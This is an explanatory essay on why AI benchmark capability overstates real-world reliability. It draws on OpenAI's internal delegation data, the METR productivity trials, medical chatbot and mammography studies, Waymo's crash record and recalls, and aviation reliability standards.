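If experts make mistakes, it seems unreasonable to demand that AI make none. If an airline's clerks get 2% of refunds wrong and an agent would get 1% wrong, waiting for a perfect agent would mean twice as many wrong refunds in the meantime. AI should also be compared with whoever would otherwise do the work. For a small firm that can't afford a statistician, the alternative to Codex may be having nobody to analyse its data, rather than hiring the winner of a competition.

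But an equal error rate is only a fair standard if the errors are equally bad. Suppose the clerks make mistakes on 2% of refunds and each mistake costs $50, for an average of $1 per refund. The agent makes mistakes on only 1% of refunds, and 99 in 100 of them also cost $50, but one in 100 sends $10,000 to a stranger. Its mistakes then cost about $1.50 per refund. The agent is more accurate than the clerks, but its errors cost the airline 50% more. This is why Perrett and colleagues want evaluations to report the size of errors as well as their number.

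Errors can also do more damage when they happen together. A clerk who misunderstands a new fare rule gets her own customers' refunds wrong until a colleague notices. If the airline uses one AI agent for everybody, the same misunderstanding affects every customer with that type of ticket on the same day. Over a year, the clerks and the agent could make the same number of mistakes, but the agent's worst day would be far worse. An airline might accept that risk if it could reverse the refunds the next morning, but a hospital using one model to set drug doses would have good reason to require an error rate well below its doctors'.

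## From test scores to real work

A hospital that tests an AI system on drug doses would probably give it complete patient records and compare its answers with a pharmacist's. On the ward, the record may lack the patient's weight, the doctor who typed the request may have confused two drugs with similar names, and the family may mention an allergy only after the AI has answered. There is also no answer key, and the patient's outcome may not show whether the dose was right, because patients get better or worse for many reasons. The stakes are also higher on the ward, where a wrong dose can kill someone.

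The newsletter Understanding AI describes the same problem in ordinary workplaces. Benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to verify, but tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people. Sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing, the goal changes halfway through, or colleagues disagree about whether the result is good. Even the office-work benchmarks that use professionals' own projects give the agent a finished brief.

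METR tried to measure how much this matters by rating its tasks for "messiness". The writer Benjamin Todd notes that AI models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. This suggests that AI models lag on messy work by some fixed amount of time, rather than being permanently unable to do it. But none of METR's tasks was as messy as original research.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

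OpenAI has data on how agents perform on tasks that its researchers actually needed done. The success rate counts only tasks that agents finished without anyone stepping in. On two-to-four-hour tasks, it rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

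Success depended heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing serving code, the software that runs a finished model and answers users' requests. Monitoring mostly requires watching for known warning signs, while serving code has to be correct and fast and work with a lot of other software, which probably explains much of the difference.

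These are estimates, because the tasks had no answer key. To produce similar figures in September, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify whether each task had succeeded. It counted only tasks whose outcomes it could determine, and grouped them by the estimated time a person would need. The November figures come from an updated version of the method.

Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes can distort the measured success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. Unclear outcomes are also likely to be more common in messy work, where agents do worse.

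An agent that can't finish a task unaided can still save time. In the September data, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The Rundown AI reports that the median respondent in an OpenAI survey of 101 people would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. This is a hypothetical answer from employees of an AI company, but it suggests that agents that fail half the time are still useful. The researchers OpenAI interviewed also complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop".

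### How delegation can bias the trend

Researchers also changed what they delegated, so the doubling from 23% to 46% may not mean that agents became twice as good. Suppose agents did not improve, and always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks. The overall success rate would still rise from 25% to 46% if researchers delegated only serving code in March, then 39% monitoring and 61% serving code in October.

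Something like this happened, though the extent is unknown. OpenAI reported in September that agents' work on monitoring had grown notably since January. Researchers also learn which tasks agents are good at and how to describe those tasks, so the same agent can succeed more often with a more experienced user.

The bias can also go the other way, because people give agents harder work as the agents improve, which lowers the success rate. In May, more than 70% of the users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gave it at least one task that would take a person more than an hour, and OpenAI found that users were moving from short exchanges towards longer and more difficult tasks. Comparing tasks within the same time band removes part of this effect, but one three-hour task can be much harder than another. The agents' true improvement could therefore be larger or smaller than reported. An ordinary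 benchmark avoids this problem by giving every new model the same tasks.

The success rate also leaves out the work that researchers never delegate. In September, high-level planning was still a tiny part of what OpenAI's agents produced. Narayanan, one of the Princeton researchers who measured agents' reliability, expects people to delegate any work they understand well enough to specify as a task, and to keep the work in between, which is essential but hard to specify. If so, people would still limit the pace of research even if agents one day completed every task delegated to them.

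### Naam's comparison

OpenAI's 46% is far below what one would expect from METR's 27-hour horizon for the best public models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) tried to measure this gap.

Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, to estimate the model's 80% horizon on METR's tasks. He compared this estimate with the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google. The estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

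Naam also estimates that the best models had a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. The internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The ratios of 33 and 41 are smaller because they use estimates for the models behind the companies' data, not for the best models available.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated Google's AI research and development from end to end, and that humans remain involved in the parts that AI is beginning to automate.

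OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of Naam's 12-minute estimate. Suppose that typical tasks in the two bands take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints. A logistic curve like METR's, fitted to the 46% and 35% success rates at those lengths, reaches 50% at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes, close to Naam's estimate. At 50% success, METR's 27 hours is about 12 times the 2.2 hours estimated from OpenAI's data, so the gap is large even without the ECI.

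The gap is wider at 80% because OpenAI's success rate falls by only 11 percentage points when tasks become twice as long, so tasks have to be very short before agents complete 80% of them. This also makes the 80% horizon uncertain, because the calculation extrapolates from tasks that take hours to tasks that take minutes. Ord's half-life model, fitted to the 46% success rate, would put the 80% horizon at 49 minutes, but it fits the longer tasks badly, predicting a success rate of 21% when the actual rate was 35%.

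### How much the objections reduce the gap

The first of Naam's three objections to his own comparison is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure. The index covers many kinds of benchmark, so a model could score high without being equally good at METR's long software tasks. But if horizons double every 3.6 months, the index would have to overstate models' progress by about 18 months to explain the whole factor of 33. A six-month overstatement would explain only a factor of about three, leaving a gap of about tenfold.

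Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. This would not change either ratio, because each compares a company's internal results with a benchmark estimate for matching models, but the ratios would be a weaker guide to the best AI in the world. Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. The 26% is not a success rate, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 46%. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's.

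The third objection is that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to find the bug behind a disappointing result when there is no bug, or to speed up a program that is already as fast as the hardware allows. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. The table uses the rough calculation above to show how OpenAI's 80% horizon would change if a share of the tasks in both bands were impossible and we excluded them.

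| Share of tasks that are impossible | Success on the other tasks, 2–4 hours | Success on the other tasks, 4–8 hours | 80% horizon | Naam's ratio of 33 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 35% | 16 minutes | 33 |
| 10% | 51% | 39% | 26 minutes | 21 |
| 20% | 58% | 44% | 44 minutes | 12 |

Impossible tasks matter so much because the standard is an 80% success rate. If a fifth of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would only just meet it. Nobody has published the true share of impossible tasks, but they seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

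The two sides may also measure human time differently. METR's times come from people who are new to a project, so the same task will look much shorter if OpenAI's estimates assume that one of its own researchers is doing it. In METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code on a few of METR's own programming problems. A difference of that size could explain most of Naam's gap, but it would not help OpenAI much, because an agent saves the time of OpenAI's own researchers.

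If the index is off by six months and 20% of the tasks are impossible, the ratio falls from 33 to about 4, and a difference in how people estimate human time could account for the rest. The ratio of 33 is therefore weak evidence about how much harder real work is than METR's tasks. But whichever explanation is correct, Naam is right that benchmark horizons overstate the length of task these companies can leave to an agent.

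### Programmers who thought they were faster

Success rates for agents working alone don't show how much AI helps the people who use it. To find that out, researchers can randomly decide who gets the AI, or which tasks people may use it for, and compare the results.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a METR experiment with 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they already wanted to do, and the researchers randomly decided whether AI was allowed on each one. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

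The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and spent time reading and correcting many that they later threw away. They also knew their projects extremely well, so the AI could tell them little that was new and lacked much of their knowledge. They could judge whether each piece of code was good, but not whether using the AI had saved time, because they couldn't also do the same task for the first time without it. This is a serious problem for any company that uses its employees' impressions to judge whether AI is working.

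This result is now mainly of historical interest because the study tested tools from early 2025. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time per task with AI. METR started a larger experiment later that year and published an update in February 2026. It estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers from the original study (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits (from 15% less to 9% more).

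METR thought that even these estimates were probably too low. Some developers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. OpenAI's data may have the opposite problem, because researchers can choose to delegate those tasks. METR concluded that AI probably sped up developers by early 2026, but that its experiment could not show by how much, and decided to change the design.

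### Patients who asked a chatbot

The developers could at least recognise bad code. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied people who were much less able to check what the AI told them. In the study, 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden and terrible headache. Each participant had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

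Given the descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for participants using them, who did no better than the control group.

Participants often left out important details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that gave only part of the information the model needed. Small differences in wording could also change the model's advice. Two participants described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

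Even so, the models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 70% of the conversations. The rate therefore fell about 25 percentage points from the original 95% before the model gave its answer, and about 35 more between that answer and the participant's decision. The models typically suggested two or more conditions, most of them wrong, and someone without medical training had no good way to pick the right one.

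The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition about 60% of the time, far more often than real people did. Tests of agents commonly use simulated users too, including the airline tasks in *τ-bench*, so they may also overestimate how well an agent would do with real customers.

The three models are from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were healthy people working from a written description. Someone who is actually ill can notice and report new symptoms, but may be too frightened or confused to describe them well. The study is strong evidence that a model's medical knowledge does not automatically reach its users, but it doesn't measure how much of that knowledge is lost with current chatbots.

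### Radiologists who read mammograms

AI has been much more successful in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). For half of the women, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

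The researchers measured how many cancers the screening missed by counting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result but before the next screening.

| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 262 | 338 |
| Interval cancers | 93 | 82 |
| Share found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |

False alarms were equally common in both groups. Earlier results from the same trial showed that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%, so the radiologists found more cancers with much less work.

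The improvement from 73.8% to 80.5% came mostly from the 76 additional cancers that radiologists with AI found at screening. There were only 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have appeared before the next screening. Finding them early may still save lives, but some may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed anyone. The trial showed, as it was designed to, that screening with AI did not miss more cancers than two radiologists do, but finding out whether it also reduces deaths would take many more years.

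### Why AI helped the radiologists and not the patients

The Swedish AI system had a much narrower task. It received a complete image in a standard format and answered the same question every time. The chatbots had to work from whatever a participant chose to type, so they could miss a condition they would have recognised from the full description.

The users were also different. Radiologists know what a tumour looks like and can dismiss an area that the AI has wrongly marked as suspicious, but most of Bean's participants could not tell which of the chatbot's suggestions to dismiss.

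The amount of checking also differed. A radiologist looked at every mammogram, and a woman with a suspicious result had further examinations before anyone treated her for cancer. Nobody checks a chatbot user's decision to lie down in a dark room when they have a brain haemorrhage.

The two trials differed in all these ways at once, so they can't show which difference mattered most. But expert users alone are probably not enough. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors on difficult written cases. The doctors had the training to judge GPT-4's suggestions, but those who could use it scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

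In the Swedish programme, the AI scored every image before anyone read it, so individual radiologists did not decide when to consult it. The score determined how many radiologists read the image. A woman with a high-risk image got a second reading even if the first radiologist saw nothing wrong.

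## Showing that failures are rare: driverless cars

The Swedish screening trial followed about 106,000 women, and its results still don't show whether AI prevents deaths from breast cancer. Rare failures, like other rare outcomes, take many observations to measure. A system that averages one fatal mistake per million uses has a 99% chance of completing a test of 10,000 uses without a fatal mistake.

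### The rule of three

Suppose an airline's refund agent handles 300 test requests without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p, its chance of getting through n requests without failing is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The airline's 300 clean requests support only the claim that the agent fails less than 1% of the time. To claim a rate below 0.1%, the airline would need 3,000 clean requests. For the same reason, METR would need about 300 flawless tasks to establish a 99% horizon. One failure in n requests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

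The rule assumes that the trials are independent, so repeating the same few requests adds little. The trials must also come from the conditions in which people will use the system, so 300 individual bookings are no evidence about group bookings. Finally, the system must stay the same, because an update can introduce a fault that no earlier trial could have revealed. Strictly speaking, a company that updates its agent every month should start counting again after each update.

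### How many miles a test needs

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. They started from the 2013 death rate on American roads, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse than that, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Google's test cars covered 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

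| What the test counts | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without a single case, to show the cars are no worse | Miles to show the cars are 20% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so an injury-free record becomes meaningful after about one-seventieth as much driving as a death-free one. The same hundred cars could finish the injury test in two months. But a good injury record is only indirect evidence about deaths, because a car could avoid nearly all minor collisions and still occasionally make a fatal mistake at high speed.

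The last column allows for some failures and gives the company an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The distances are long because the two rates are close together, and a much safer car would need far fewer miles. If a fleet caused 82% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, 435 million miles would give it a roughly 80% chance of showing that it was no worse than them in a test that allows one death.

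Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety by test-driving alone before letting the public ride. They recommended simulation, other kinds of testing and small pilot services, with rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in, and this is roughly what happened.

### From desert races to taxis

RALPH steered most of the way across America in 1995, but researchers were on board to take over. In March 2004 the US military's research agency, DARPA, offered a million dollars for a vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert with nobody inside. Fifteen vehicles started and none finished; the best got a little over seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and in 2007 six finished a race through a mock town, where they had to obey traffic rules and avoid other cars.

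Going from seven miles to a finished course in 19 months was remarkable progress. But the races took place on closed courses, DARPA's staff could stop any vehicle by radio, and a team needed to succeed only once.

Google hired several of the engineers and started its own project in 2009. In 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Both were wrong, but people had reason to believe such forecasts. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rode in one of Google's cars around Palo Alto in about 2014. He recalls that the drive was perfect and that he thought the product was very close to ready.

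Google's project became Waymo, now a separate company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. The first public rides came about six years after Karpathy's perfect ride and were limited to part of the Phoenix area.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

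| Type of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. Even in the last row, which has only three crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The more important question is whether the human figures are a fair comparison.

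Waymo calculated the human crash rates from police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counted only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis normally use, and left out freeways. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so it gave more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It also raised the human injury figure because American drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about three quarters. The airbag comparison shows an 82% reduction without any such correction.

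The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That average is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow the taxis, since those drivers are already on its roads. But it doesn't show that a Waymo is five times safer than a sober, careful driver. Human drivers also have older cars on average, though this seems to matter little. In a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for recent models.

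Waymo also could not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Its taxis sometimes travel empty, so there are fewer people on board to hurt, but its figures are just as good for airbag deployments, which happen in empty cars too. The cars can also request information from remote staff in confusing situations, so the record reflects the performance of the cars and staff together.

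Waymo ran this analysis itself, but it published the underlying data, and researchers can check the crashes against reports that federal law requires. Its methods have also appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The best outside check is *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers.

IIHS researchers took crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and events that weren't really crashes, and judged which of the rest an ordinary person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. That is close to Waymo's 82%, which is reassuring because IIHS selected and classified the crashes independently. But it relied on Waymo for the mileage,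 which companies don't have to disclose. Other driverless car companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

The two analyses differ widely in San Francisco. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there, its largest in any city, while IIHS found only 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, compared with 76% fewer in Phoenix. Minor crashes and injury crashes may well follow different patterns, and 64 crashes across four cities is a small sample. But Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, more than three times its benchmark for Phoenix, so the overall result depends heavily on one city's benchmark. Without San Francisco, Waymo's own numbers still give an excellent reduction of about 73%.

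Waymo's 271 million miles are close to the 275 million in the RAND calculation, but they don't settle the question about deaths. RAND's figure applies only if no one dies in those miles, and the national death rate includes freeways and country roads, which Waymo's comparison leaves out. Waymo says it has not driven enough to assess fatal crashes separately.

The company has also updated its software many times, which breaks the assumption that the system stays the same. However, Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes after about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported the same reduction after 220 million. If a recent version had been much more dangerous on ordinary streets, the cumulative reduction would probably have started to shrink.

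### Closed lanes and school buses

In April and May 2026, several Waymo cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area drove past closed ramps and into freeway construction zones. In June the company recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. A recall of this kind is usually a software update that doesn't require a garage visit. The cars later returned to the freeways.

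*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, when three cars entered the same construction closure. The next day, another car tried to overtake police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

California barred Waymo from its freeways on 11 November. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the repeated incursions an imminent hazard and noted that they had continued despite an earlier restriction and the company's corrections. Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere else too. It then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars twice on the same day. One recall concerned closed lanes, and Waymo's only remedy so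 far was to keep its cars off freeways.

The other recall concerned hand signals. A Waymo car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, something blocked the officer from view, and the car was in a collision. Waymo had already updated the software before it announced the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Federal regulators were also asking why Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses. Most of those violations came after a late 2025 update that was supposed to prevent them.

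The closed-lane incidents don't affect the 82% figure, because Waymo's comparison excludes freeways and nobody was hurt in the incidents. Even on ordinary streets, a dangerous behavior can go a long time without affecting the injury rate. If passing a stopped school bus injured a child once in 1,000 times, there would be a 90% chance that the first 100 violations injured nobody.

Most people handle these situations by understanding what is going on. A driver who has never seen police weave across a freeway to slow traffic can usually guess that she shouldn't overtake them. The incidents show that a system can be much safer than people on average and still make mistakes that an ordinary driver would find bizarre. They don't prove that Waymo's cars are worse than people at avoiding closed lanes or stopping for school buses, because human drivers make those mistakes too.

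The three cars in one closure ran the same software and met the same cones, so their failures weren't independent and were closer to one failure than to three. Similarly, a million miles from 1,000 identical cars on the same few roads are weaker evidence than a million miles in varied conditions. Shared software also has an advantage, because one good correction improves every car.

But Waymo then has to show that the correction works, and miles are a poor measure of that, because even millions of miles on open roads would not test how the cars handle closed lanes. By the rule of three, showing that the cars mishandle fewer than 1% of closed lanes would take about 300 different closures without a mistake.

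### The march of nines

Karpathy has a general explanation for why it took so long to get from his perfect drive to a working service. Engineers often count reliability in nines, where 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each additional nine removes 90% of the remaining failures. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy called progress in self-driving a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. He estimated that his team at Tesla achieved two or three nines in about five years.

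This would explain the missed forecasts. Someone who sees a car's reliability go from 0% to 90% in two years may expect the last 10% to take a few months. On Karpathy's account, reaching 99.999% would take another eight years.

The claim is hard to test precisely because no company publishes how much work each improvement took. The number of nines also depends on the unit. Human drivers complete 99.9996% of miles without an injury crash, which is more than five nines, while Waymo's cars complete 99.99993%. This 82% reduction in injury crashes adds only about three quarters of a nine. The reduction also stayed at 82% as Waymo's total distance grew from 170 million miles to 271 million. This may be partly because Waymo cannot prevent every crash that other drivers cause, and partly because it was expanding into new cities then.

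An old software experiment gives better evidence. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, use data on a program whose developers fixed its bugs one at a time. The program failed on 98% of inputs at the first recorded stage and on about 0.08% at the sixth. Five fixes therefore added about three nines of reliability, an average of between one and two fixes per nine. If each bug takes about the same effort to fix, this fits Karpathy's rule fairly well.

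Failures take longer to find as they become rarer. A tester needs about ten tries to see a failure in a program that fails on one input in ten, and about 1,000 tries if it fails on one in 1,000. The time needed to find the next failure therefore grows tenfold with each added nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example), even if the work of fixing it stays the same.

A driverless car company can partly get around this problem by driving more. Google's cars took six years to cover their first 1.3 million miles, whereas Waymo's covered about 50 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Simulation can add more miles, but only in situations its designers thought to include. A company with a small fleet and no simulator would find each additional nine of reliability much harder than the last.

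Developers also have to build up reliability again whenever conditions change. Waymo had reached many nines of reliability on city streets when it opened freeway rides, but it had not solved the problem of closed freeway lanes. It also hasn't been able to measure how its cars perform in heavy snow, because its main cities get hardly any. Karpathy told Patel that self-driving was still nowhere near finished for reasons like these, and that more people were helping the cars remotely than passengers might expect. He acknowledged that he didn't know in detail how Waymo's system worked.

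Patel objected that much of the decade went into giving cars basic perception and common sense, which current AI models already have. If so, the next product might reach the same number of nines in fewer years. Karpathy was not convinced, because language models still have many gaps of their own. The experience of one industry can't settle this, and self-driving may be an unusually slow case because a failure can kill someone and each new car is expensive.

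### One catastrophic error in a billion hours

Aviation requires far higher reliability than driving. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The 2013 death rate on American roads works out to about 270 deaths per billion hours of driving, assuming a speed of 25 miles an hour.

Testing alone cannot show that an aircraft system meets such a target. By the rule of three, doing so would require three billion hours without a catastrophic error, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered whether engineers could instead extrapolate from the rate at which bugs disappear. For the program above, they projected that reaching one failure in a billion ten-hour flights would take 23 fixes. At ten inputs a second, finding the last of those bugs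 would take about 340,000 years.

Engineers therefore get most of their confidence from the design. Suppose an aircraft needs only one of two identical pumps, and each has a one in 100,000 chance of failing in any given hour. If they fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. Testing 100 pumps for about four months without a failure would support the figure for one pump, and engineers can then calculate the chance of a double failure without having to observe one.

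The multiplication is valid only if the pumps fail independently, so engineers look for anything that could disable both at once, such as a shared power cable. Independence is usually a wrong assumption for software, because two computers running the same program will make the same mistake on the same input. Engineers can ask separate teams to write separate programs, but Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can show these programs fail independently at such low rates, and experiments gave them reason to doubt that they do.

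Aviation regulators therefore also look at how developers wrote and checked critical software. Developers trace each part of the program back to a written requirement, review it and test every branch. They also work out what the aircraft would do if that part failed. These steps give engineers reasons to believe that they have found and removed the ways the system could fail catastrophically, and decades of safe flights have supported that belief. However, the steps don't measure a failure rate of one in a billion.

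These methods are harder to apply to a driverless car or a language model. Much of their behaviour comes from training on examples, so nobody can point to the line of code that makes the car stop for a school bus. Waymo does prepare a "safety case" before it releases new software, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, supported by evidence from design analysis, simulation and driving.

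One Waymo study reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This evidence about deaths is useful because Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough real miles to provide it. But the study included only crashes that had happened to human drivers, so it could not reveal mistakes that only a driverless car would make.

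## Does reliability follow from capability?

Driverless taxis arrived years later than the industry had promised, but they now injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. If other AI systems follow the same path, the gap between demonstrations and reliable work is only a delay. The argument goes like this:

1. As AI models improve, they succeed more often at any given task.
2. Models will keep improving.
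3. Therefore, every task will eventually reach whatever level of reliability people require.

The best evidence that reliability follows from capability is that METR's 50% and 80% time horizons have grown at similar rates. If models were only getting better at succeeding occasionally on long tasks, the 80% horizon would have grown more slowly.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

People who predicted slow progress have also tended to be wrong. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Most forecasters expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that models would solve only 32% of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They had solved 94% by September. In a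 December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium problems until about 2054.

The evening before Alpöge announced his proof, someone at a dinner asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls warning that people should no longer be sure of such things.

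Todd blames his low forecasts partly on misreading benchmark scores. When ability grows steadily, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. Similarly, a rise from 98% to 99% looks tiny but halves the number of failures.

Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Epoch AI found that the median survey forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% predicted, 40.7% achieved), though 20 percentage points too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, checked their own scenario of very fast progress and found that actual progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure they later revised to 75%.

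Nearly all of these forecasts were about capability. The 80% horizon comes closest to measuring reliability, but it still allows an agent to fail one task in five. Todd and most other forecasters also correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Unreliable agents would explain the lack of a large effect, but so would the time companies need to reorganise work around a new technology.

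### How long the delay would be

Even if the argument is correct, the wait depends on how much reliability a task needs. The table shows how long it would take the best models to reach higher success rates on a task they complete half the time today, if horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months. It uses Ord's half-life model and a logistic curve as shallow as METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Success rate needed | Half-life model | Logistic curve |
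|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 months | 12 months |
| 99% | 22 months | 40 months |
| 99.9% | 34 months | 60 months |
| 99.99% | 46 months | 80 months |

Each additional nine takes 12 months on one curve and 20 on the other. If developers work at a steady pace, this agrees with Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same amount of work. If horizons doubled every seven months, as they did until early 2025, every wait in the table would be almost twice as long.

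These are extrapolations, because METR publishes no horizon above 80%. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, makes this objection in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* to people who were alarmed by METR's results in the spring. He points out that without data at 95% or 99%, nobody knows whether those curves will keep rising. He compares the extrapolation to assuming that a baby who doubles in weight in four months will keep doubling at that rate until college.

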